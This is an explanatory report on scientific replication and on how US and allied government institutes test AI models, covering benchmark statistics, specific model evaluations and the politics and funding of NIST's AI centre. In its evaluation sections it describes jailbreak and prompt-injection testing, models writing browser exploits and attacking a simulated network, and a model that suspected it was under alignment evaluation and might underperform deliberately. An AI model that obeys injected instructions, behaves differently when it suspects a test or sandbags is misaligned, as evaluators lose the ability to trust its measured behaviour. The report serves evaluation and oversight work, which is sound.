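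The NIST scientist Anne Plant opposes having a third party check everybody's results. In *Build Confidence in Science by Embracing Uncertainty Rather Than Chasing Reproducibility*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, she recalls a colleague asking "who checks the checkers?" She also describes five government laboratories that tested how toxic the same nanoparticles were to cells and at first got very different results. The laboratories needed years of control experiments to find the causes and get consistent results. Plant considers that much effort impractical for most basic research and would rather fund tools that record experimental details.

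Asking for objections in advance is the best protection against excuses after a failed replication. In one of the cancer replications, the team could not get all the original cell lines and proposed others from the same type of tumour. The reviewers raised no concerns about this when they read the plan. After the treatment showed no significant effect, they suggested the different cells as a reason and wanted the team to call the result inconclusive. The team refused because nobody had tested that explanation.

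A replicator also has to distinguish a finding that doesn't hold up from an experiment that didn't work. In another case, the cancer team needed at least 80% of its cells to carry a certain gene before it could start the main test. It never reached that level, even with the original researchers' advice, so it stopped and recorded the claim as untested. If only one laboratory can get an experiment to work, the finding may still be true, but other scientists can't build on it until somebody works out why the experiment fails elsewhere.

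### Which findings are worth repeating

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the US health secretary, suggested at his confirmation hearing that at least 20% of NIH's budget should go to replication. That would be almost $10 billion a year. IFP tried to calculate a more sensible amount by comparing the cost of a replication with the research money it might save:

return = (chance of overturning the finding × new studies redirected × cost of a new study) / cost of the replication

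A return of 1 means that a replication is as good a use of money as new research. IFP assumes that a typical NIH-funded paper costs $300,000 and a replication $75,000. Suppose a paper came out three years ago, will get 50 citations over 15 years and has an 11% chance of being wrong. By IFP's figures, a failed replication would prevent about ten of those citations. Most citations make little difference to the research that contains them, so preventing one redirects only about 0.036 of a study on average. The expected saving is 0.11 × 10 × 0.036 × $300,000, or roughly $12,000, which is a return of 0.16 on the $75,000 replication. Replicating an average paper is therefore a much worse use of money than new research.

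The return rises steeply for papers that are more influential and more doubtful. But IFP took its cost from the cancer project and used about $53,000 per paper, before overheads. Errington and colleagues report almost the same cost per experiment, and they completed an average of 2.2 experiments per paper. The last column below corrects for this.

| Expected citations | Chance of being wrong | IFP's return | Return at 2.2 times the cost |
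|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 20% | 1.36 | 0.63 |
| 600 | 33% | 7.77 | 3.6 |

At the higher cost, only the most influential and doubtful of these papers is worth repeating. Delay also lowers the return. For the paper with 200 citations, IFP's return falls from 1.36 to 0.71 if the replication appears six years after the original instead of three, because by then other scientists have done much of the work that builds on the original. The cancer project averaged almost four years per study, which would be too slow for many papers.

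IFP concludes that NIH could usefully spend about $675 million a year, or 1.4% of its budget, on replications. That figure is probably too high if each replication costs twice as much as IFP assumed. But the calculation leaves out the harm that wrong findings do to patients and most of the benefit of confirming correct ones. The 11% chance of error is also shaky, since it comes from the Institute for Replication's reports and not from laboratory experiments. NIH plans to spend only about $32 million a year, so the centres should be able to find enough worthwhile studies even if IFP's estimate is several times too high.

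### Claims that scientists check anyway

Research findings may not need an institute to verify them, because scientists already test the claims that matter. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Such a material would have transformed electrical engineering, and laboratories around the world began making it within days. By mid-August they had shown that an impurity, copper sulphide, explained the sudden drop in electrical resistance, and that ordinary magnetism could explain why some samples partly floated above a magnet. A German team grew pure crystals and found that they were insulators.

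LK-99 was unusually easy to check because the ingredients were common and the recipe took only a few days. Anyone who confirmed or refuted the claim could also expect worldwide attention. Far fewer laboratories volunteer to repeat a study that needs hundreds of mice and a year of work. Many do try to build on such studies, but IFP notes that students who cannot get a famous result to work often blame themselves and move on without telling anyone, so the next laboratory makes the same attempt.

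Errors in research can survive for a long time. The ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs that had seemed to slow the disease in mice, and none worked. Eight had already failed in clinical trials that involved thousands of patients and cost millions of dollars. A replication institute would be most useful for claims like these, which are expensive to check but which doctors or other researchers are about to rely on.

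### Political use of an official verdict

An official list of failed findings would also help people who want to discredit science for other reasons. Plant complains that politicians, activists and lobbyists already use general talk of irreproducibility to dismiss results they dislike. President Trump's order "Restoring Gold Standard Science", signed on May 23, 2025, requires federal agencies to use science that is, among other things, reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest. Few scientists would object to these principles, and reformers had promoted many of them for years. But the order also makes a senior appointee in each agency responsible for handling alleged violations and correcting the scientific information involved.

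Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order. They feared that, because no study is perfect, political appointees would use it to reject inconvenient research on subjects such as climate change or vaccines. NIH's replication work is now part of this policy. NIH (2026) describes its new replication website as aligned with its "Gold Standard Science framework".

Somebody could abuse a replication programme without falsifying anything, just by choosing what to test. If each replication has an 80% chance of confirming a true finding, the chance that at least one of ten true findings fails to replicate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An official who disliked a field could order ten replications and would very likely get a failure to publicise. Tyner and colleagues warn that a single failed replication does not show that the original was wrong, but the official could easily leave that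 warning out of a press release.

An institute could reduce this risk by publishing its rules for choosing studies, picking some at random, and reporting every result with its uncertainty and a reply from the original researchers. It would also need protection from the government in power, which NIST does not fully have. In 1953 the commerce secretary briefly forced out the Bureau's director over its tests of a battery additive. Replication results would probably attract more pressure, because they could affect drugs, schools and environmental rules.

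### Results produced by AI

Mathematics is the one field where a machine can check a new result almost completely. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Anyone can run it on their own computer, so nobody needs to trust the author or a testing institute.

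Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what people think it does. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem that looks familiar but means something else. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof.

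In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A proof checker cannot determine whether such a formal theorem is about Yang–Mills theory as physicists understand it. A theorem stating only that some quantum theory obeys the usual axioms would have been far too weak, because theories of particles that never interact already satisfy them. A committee of five outside experts made that judgment and accepted the proof in November. Its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also objects that the earlier human work behind the proof did not receive proper credit,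 which software cannot check either.

No program can check a laboratory finding in this way. If an AI system reports that a compound kills cancer cells, software can look for mistakes in the statistics, but somebody still has to grow the cells and add the compound. IFP expects that AI will soon help mainly with studies whose data, and ideally code, are public. AI will probably produce new findings much faster than laboratories can repeat them, so replicators will have to choose more carefully which ones to test. SCORE found that people could predict with 76% to 78% accuracy which claims would replicate, while three automated systems did not do so consistently. Those systems came from a programme that began in 2019, and current models may do better.

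AI could also remove one of the cancer project's biggest obstacles, having to rely on the original researchers' memory or goodwill to find out what they did. Plant expects language models to make it easier to record what happens in an experiment, and describes a non-profit, Cultivarium, that is developing a system to do this from video and sound. But if the supplier had mislabelled the cells, even a full record would contain the wrong name, and a second laboratory that ordered from the same supplier could get the same wrong result.

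## How government institutes measure AI models

The team that repeated the cancer experiments struggled to get the original materials, while an institute that wants to test an AI model can often download an exact copy within hours. Measuring the model's ability is harder, because the score depends on which tasks the institute sets and how it runs the model, and nobody has defined a unit of AI ability.

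### One evaluation from start to finish

The Chinese company Z.ai released the language model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, finished assessing the model on July 8 and published the assessment on July 17, according to its summary (CAISI, 2026).

GLM-5.2 is an *open-weight* model, meaning Z.ai published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the centre downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or substitute a better model. The centre used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to offer the same one to its customers. It also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results, which suggests it had set the model up correctly.

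OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights secret, so NIST's AI centre, CAISI, has to send its questions to models on other people's servers. NIST (2026) lists agreements with three leading developers that give CAISI access to models before and after release. The agreements also let CAISI try to break the models' safeguards, which the terms of service would otherwise forbid. CAISI shares its results with the developers in confidence. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) describes an agreement under which CAISI is studying ways to run a test while the model, the data or the questions stay secret.

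The centre measured GLM-5.2's abilities with nine *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Three use high-school competition mathematics problems and two use science questions. SWE-Bench Verified contains 489 real problems from 12 software projects. In PortBench, whose tasks the centre keeps secret, the model must rewrite a program in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking puzzles.

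The last benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty code and the official fix, and must write the most powerful attack it can. A program runs the attack and checks for 16 *flags*, which range from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants.

On the software and hacking tasks, the model worked as an *agent*: it chose an action, such as running a command, read the result and chose again. The centre limited how long this could go on. For PortBench and the hacking puzzles, the limit was 1 million weighted tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which the centre counts as follows:

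weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

A run that wrote 200,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which 1 million were distinct and most of the rest were its own history reread, would count as 830,000 tokens against the budget. A larger budget might have raised the scores. The wording of the instructions also affected them. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The centre tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

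These are some of the scores, in per cent, with their standard errors:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | not tested | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
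| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |

To combine the benchmarks, the centre borrows *item response theory* from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The centre uses the results of 35 models to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and scales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It then looks for an American model at the same level as the one being evaluated. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

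The centre also tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with misuse. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the centre used *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Even the refusals are weak evidence of safety, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it so that it stops refusing.

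In another test, the centre hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they would take control of the model. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. The centre then used a program that repeatedly generated new attacks, and reported how the success rate rose with the number of attempts. This is more useful than a single score because it suggests roughly how much work a real attacker would need to do.

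### The eight-month gap

The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, shows how much a model's measured performance depends on the choice of tests. In May 2026 CAISI reported an overall score of 800 points for V4 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks on which V4 has an even chance. The centre concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, but by DeepSeek's own figures it was about two months behind.

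The centre had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. V4's deficit varied widely by subject. It was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, so a buyer who wanted a model for mathematics would hardly have noticed a gap. But it was 34 points behind on PortBench, and on a test of abstract reasoning with unpublished questions it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%. The centre gave equal weight to five fields, which is reasonable but arbitrary.

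Some of the centre's other choices are easier to criticise. It ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only hacking benchmark in the main results, and used its statistical model to estimate the full score of 32%. That estimate is less informative than a full test would be. The centre admits that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets. It compared V4's costs with those of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because no other met its criteria for price and performance. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

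The centre also has a stake in the subject that NIST does not have when it tests face recognition software. NIST lists tracking "strategic competition" between the United States and China among the centre's tasks, and the White House has told the centre to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Nothing in the GLM-5.2 report suggests that the centre distorted its results, and some of them favour Z.ai. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public benchmarks, but outsiders cannot repeat PortBench, the benchmark on which GLM-5.2 was furthest behind GPT-5.5.

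### How much a score can prove

In January 2026 the centre issued a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), evaluators following the guide should write down what ability they want to measure, and whether a benchmark measures it directly or only measures something related. They should also decide carefully whether to give a model internet access, because it might look up the answers. When they publish, they should state the uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

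The uncertainty is often larger than readers of a leaderboard would expect. Suppose that a model answers 140 of 200 independent questions correctly. Its score is 70%, with a standard error of:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

The standard error of the first model's score is 3.2 percentage points. If a rival scores 74%, with a standard error of 3.1 points, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.1²), or about 4.5 points, which is larger than the rival's 4-point lead. Two equally good models would score at least 4 points apart more than a third of the time. The test would need about 970 questions for a 4-point lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

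An evaluator can learn more by comparing the two models question by question. The rival answered eight more questions correctly. If the models agreed on all the others, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If they disagreed on 40 questions, with the rival right on 24 and the other model right on 16, the same lead would be weak evidence that the rival is better. Institutes should therefore publish results for individual questions when secrecy allows.

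These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and many are not. A model that misunderstands a program will probably fail to fix several of its bugs. If questions come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by this factor:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 groups of ten questions and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the standard error of the 70% score rises by a factor of about 1.67, from 3.2 to 5.4 points. The 200 questions then give only as much precision as about 71 independent ones.

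The centre's own ExploitBench figures seem to treat related results as independent. The benchmark has only 41 tasks, but GLM-5.2's standard error of 0.9 points matches the simple formula for about 2,000 independent results, and the other models' errors fit the same number. The centre probably counted each of the 16 flags in three attempts at every task as a separate question, which makes 1,968. The flags are closely related, since an attack that can run any code will normally capture the lesser ones too. If every attempt captured either all the flags or none, the standard error could be as high as 6.4 points. The true figure is probably well below that, because many attempts capture only some of the flags. After correcting for this, GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 would probably still be meaningful, but its 2.6-point lead over Opus 4.8 would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

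The right standard error also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis, and distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider class of tasks that the benchmark represents. Buyers and regulators nearly always care about the wider class. If a model gets the same 140 of 200 questions right every time, its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 70%, with no statistical error. But the estimate of its accuracy on similar questions still has a standard error of 3.2 points, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Repeating the same test would not reduce that uncertainty.

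### What people can do with a model

Governments worry more about a model's *uplift* than about its exam results. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. On November 24, 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* announced a draft guide to measuring uplift and invited comments until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

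The most direct method is an experiment in which chance decides who may use the model. Suppose that 12 of 30 novices complete a laboratory task with its help, compared with 6 of 30 without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.115

The 95% range runs from roughly −3 to 43 points, so the model could have helped a great deal or not at all. A study with four times as many people would halve the range, but by the time it finished, a newer model would probably have replaced the one in the study.

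Benchmarks are a cheaper substitute for testing what people can do with a model's help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, which the company Scale AI developed with NIST's centre. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot be trained on them. It tested about 30 models, which were typically about 50% accurate, while the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible dangerous use. Scale presents the benchmark as a way to study how much a novice could gain, but it scores only the models' answers, and a correct answer may be useless to a novice who cannot carry out the procedure.

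### When several institutes test the same model

The centre often works with UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body. In 2024 the two jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release and before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* acknowledges that the model's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two bodies could run.

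Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never ran code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 might still succeed on as many as 7% of similar flaws, by the rule that an event that doesn't occur in n trials can still have a probability of up to about 3/n.

The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected networks.

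UK AISI separately found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer attacks. The first finding matches the American result. Because the two institutes used partly different tests, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

Comparing raw scores is harder. Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench in autumn 2026, as a Japanese news site recounts in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Several organisations have thus tested the same models on the same 41 tasks, in what amounts to an unplanned interlaboratory comparison. The table converts all the scores to percentages:

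| Model | Japan, first settings | Japan, corrected settings | CAISI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21.4 | 24 (UK AISI and CAISI) |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.8 | 52.1 | about 61 | about 54 (Z.ai) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6 | not retested | 38.1 | none |

Some of these differences have known causes. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts at each task and counted the best, while Japan's institute allowed one. The joint British and American report does not explain why GLM-5.2 scored 24% there and 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier.

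The Japanese institute's first result for GLM-5.3 was badly wrong. The institute expected the new model to beat GLM-5.2, but it scored far lower. The institute found in the logs that the model had never submitted an attack for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three settings that controlled how the software handled the model's reasoning, including whether the software sent earlier reasoning back to the model. The score rose from 0.61 to 8.34 out of 16. Because the institute changed all three settings together, it does not know which had the largest effect.

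The staff looked for a fault because the score was implausible. If the wrong settings had given GLM-5.3 a score slightly above its predecessor's, they might have published it. Schlamminger had the same worry about measurements of gravity. But AI tests are easier to repeat than gravity experiments. The corrected GLM-5.3 run cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours of computing time, whereas NIST needed years to repeat BIPM's gravity experiment.

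Government evaluators have begun to agree on methods. The centre started an international network in November 2024. Its members are now the European Union and government bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In February 2026 the network published key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) links them to the centre's work on AI 800-2. The members have also run joint tests to learn which differences in method affect the results. But they have no public database of comparison results like the one the measurement institutes have.

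Other measurement institutes mostly work on narrower AI systems. France's LNE has tested language software since 2008, and in 2021 it began certifying the processes companies use to develop and maintain AI. It also belongs to INESIA, the French AI evaluation institute founded in 2025. Britain's NPL studies how to quantify the uncertainty of machine learning outputs, for example in medical imaging, and helps run a national centre for AI standards. A good result is easier to define for a program that measures tumours than for one that answers any question.

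### Scores without a unit

A model's total in the centre's ability points depends on the mix of benchmarks, whereas a length in millimetres is the same whichever ruler the laboratory uses. The centre's statistical model assumes that ability is a single quantity, which implies that the ratio of GPT-5.5's odds of success to GLM-5.2's should be about the same on every benchmark. The ratio is about 1.3 on FrontierScience, 1.4 on SWE-Bench Verified, 3.7 on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 5 on PortBench. Mixing easy and hard tasks distorts these ratios somewhat, but the stated errors are too small to explain the range. The mix also changes between reports, and the abstract reasoning test in the May report on DeepSeek was missing from the July results for GLM-5.2.

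Different laboratories can test the same open-weight model, because the weights do not degrade and every laboratory can have an identical copy. Models that companies run on their own servers, however, can change without notice. Even with identical weights, results depend on the prompt, the tools, the budget and the evaluator's skill in drawing out the model's abilities.

Mistakes of this kind usually make a model look weaker than it is. When metrologists' results disagree, they can take a weighted mean because they expect errors in both directions. But a mean of Japan's two GLM-5.3 scores would be meaningless, and the higher score is clearly the better estimate. Japan's institute warns that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks it. Someone planning an attack can spend months trying other prompts and tools.

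Leaked questions raise a model's score. If a model can solve 60% of the tasks but has memorised the answers to a tenth of them, it will score 0.9 × 60% + 10%, or 64%. ExploitBench uses published flaws, so models may have seen the solutions during training. PortBench avoids this problem by keeping its tasks secret. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench, as one would expect if leaked answers had helped it on the public test. But the two benchmarks also require different skills, which could explain the difference.

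Benchmarks often fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, even when nothing has leaked. On ExploitBench, the model attacks V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox and other protections that surround it in a real browser. A high score shows that the model can build one part of an attack, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could take over somebody's computer. Many benchmarks have worse problems. In 2025 Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models.

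Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of one leading model almost always considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This does not prove that the model changed its behaviour, but evaluators cannot assume that good behaviour in such a test will continue in real use, just as a clean laboratory result did not show that a Volkswagen was clean on the road. The problem is smaller for tests of ability, because a model that produces a working attack has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test. A failure, however, might be deliberate.

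### The comparison with temperature

Optimists about a science of AI measurement point out that other quantities also began without agreed units. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how early thermometer makers proposed unreliable fixed points, such as the melting point of butter. They also could not check whether mercury expanded evenly with temperature without a thermometer they already trusted.

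In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault evaluated thermometers by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely, so he preferred them, a choice that required no theory of what temperature was. AI evaluators could apply the same test by writing two versions of a benchmark with different questions and checking whether the same models differ by the same amount on both.

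Some researchers want to start with the concepts instead. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI evaluators should borrow from the social sciences, which have long measured contested ideas such as democracy. Evaluators would first define what they mean by "reasoning", for example, then design a test for it, and check the definition and the test separately. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed rating the demands of every task on 18 fixed scales, such as how much knowledge or attention it requires. A model's ability on each scale would be the level of demand it can usually handle. These scales would come closer to units of measurement, because they would not shift whenever somebody added a benchmark or a new model.

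The history of temperature measurement is a reason to be patient with AI measurement, but the two differ in one important way. Developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, whereas building thermometers did not change the boiling point of water. A benchmark that predicts real performance this year may therefore stop doing so next year, even if nobody cheats. AI institutes will need to keep checking their benchmarks against results from actual use.

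In the meantime, evaluators could copy how engineers measure the octane rating of petrol, which indicates how well a fuel resists igniting too early. Engineers burn the fuel in a standard engine and compare it with mixtures of two reference fuels. AI institutes could similarly agree on a few open-weight reference models and publish their scores next to those of every new model. If two institutes got different scores for the same reference model, they would know their methods differed. But this would not have caught Japan's mistake. The wrong settings reduced GLM-5.2's score only from 21.0% to 17.5%, so a laboratory that used it as the reference would have seen little sign of a problem before testing GLM-5.3. Physical reference materials have the same limitation, since a laboratory can measure certified milk powder correctly and still get chocolate wrong.

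## Who controls and funds the US AI testing centre

Shared reference models would make AI test results easier to compare, but a neutral tester also needs companies to give it access to their models and somebody to pay its staff. Its leaders need to know they will not be fired over an unwelcome result. It must be free to publish its findings, and somebody must be required to act on them. In 2026 NIST's AI testing centre had good access to models but little money and no legal authority. It had three directors in four months, and White House officials could stop its reports.

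### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023 to lead federal work on AI safety, including tests of advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk notes that the new name dropped the word "safety" and that the centre's mission statement also changed. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected the centre to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models.

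The trouble over the centre's leadership began in April 2026, when Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for only four days. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in a dispute with the company, which it had declared a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A director who used to work for a company that the centre tests may have a conflict of interest. But the White House does not seem to have objected to industry ties in general, since Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, had come from OpenAI and kept his job.

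Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in President Trump's first term, replaced Burns. In May the Commerce Department announced that the centre would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. It had also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Later that month the department removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In July, however, Microsoft's account of its partnership, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, was still online, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing models.

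On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate process for testing the hacking abilities of advanced AI models. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) says that the Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, run a "classified benchmarking process" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Companies may choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August.

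A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

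Fall resigned in July, three months after he started. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre and still held both jobs in November.

By then it was unclear whom the staff answered to. On September 29 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both to help manage the centre.

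On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials and probably describes the same arrangement as The Information's report. The centre is still formally part of NIST.

### What the centre stopped publishing

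The ABC News story states that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This is too broad. NIST's own list of the centre's work includes several items from after the June order:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 |
| Late July | Joint assessment with UK AISI of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
| After August 14 | Evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| October | Guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing |
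| November 24 | Draft guide to measuring uplift |

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, such as keeping evidence, shutting down the agent and notifying the government.

All three models in the table are Chinese. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the June order as covering public reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. NIST's list appears to contain no report focused on American models since the AI Safety Institute's joint tests with UK AISI in 2024, so the centre had published none for well over a year before the order. The order mainly prevented new reports, including any on the models that five American companies had just agreed to submit.

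The centre still publishes some results for American models, because it uses them for comparison. More than five weeks after the Journal's story, its GLM-5.2 assessment gave hacking scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Those scores showed how well American models can hack, so officials may have been more concerned about unreleased models and specific weaknesses, or they may have relaxed the pause by July. Budd, a Republican, had written to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 30 asking them to let the centre publish as much as possible. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

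### Money and influence compared with Britain

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The estimates for UK AISI also look inconsistent until they are converted to dollars:

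| Body | 2026 funding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI/CAISSI | up to $10 million | Appropriation for the fiscal year (Roll Call) |
| CAISI/CAISSI | about $15 million | Appropriation plus half of the loan (Transformer) |
| UK AISI | about $80 million | Eight times $10 million (ABC News) |
| UK AISI | just under $90 million | "Almost six times" $15 million (Transformer) |

The two sources therefore give similar figures for Britain's spending, $80 million to $90 million a year. NIST's budget lists $56 million for AI in 2026, but most of that goes to work outside the centre.

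Running a benchmark is cheap, as Japan's corrected test of GLM-5.3 showed. The centre needs most of its money for people who can design tests, find jailbreaks and notice when a result is wrong, and AI companies compete for the same people. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the centre. A two-year loan also makes it hard to hire anyone permanently.

Britain's institute also seems to have more influence with the companies. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is imperfect evidence, because CAISI gives its findings in confidence to developers, who may have fixed problems without crediting it. But the companies could also have left out the British findings.

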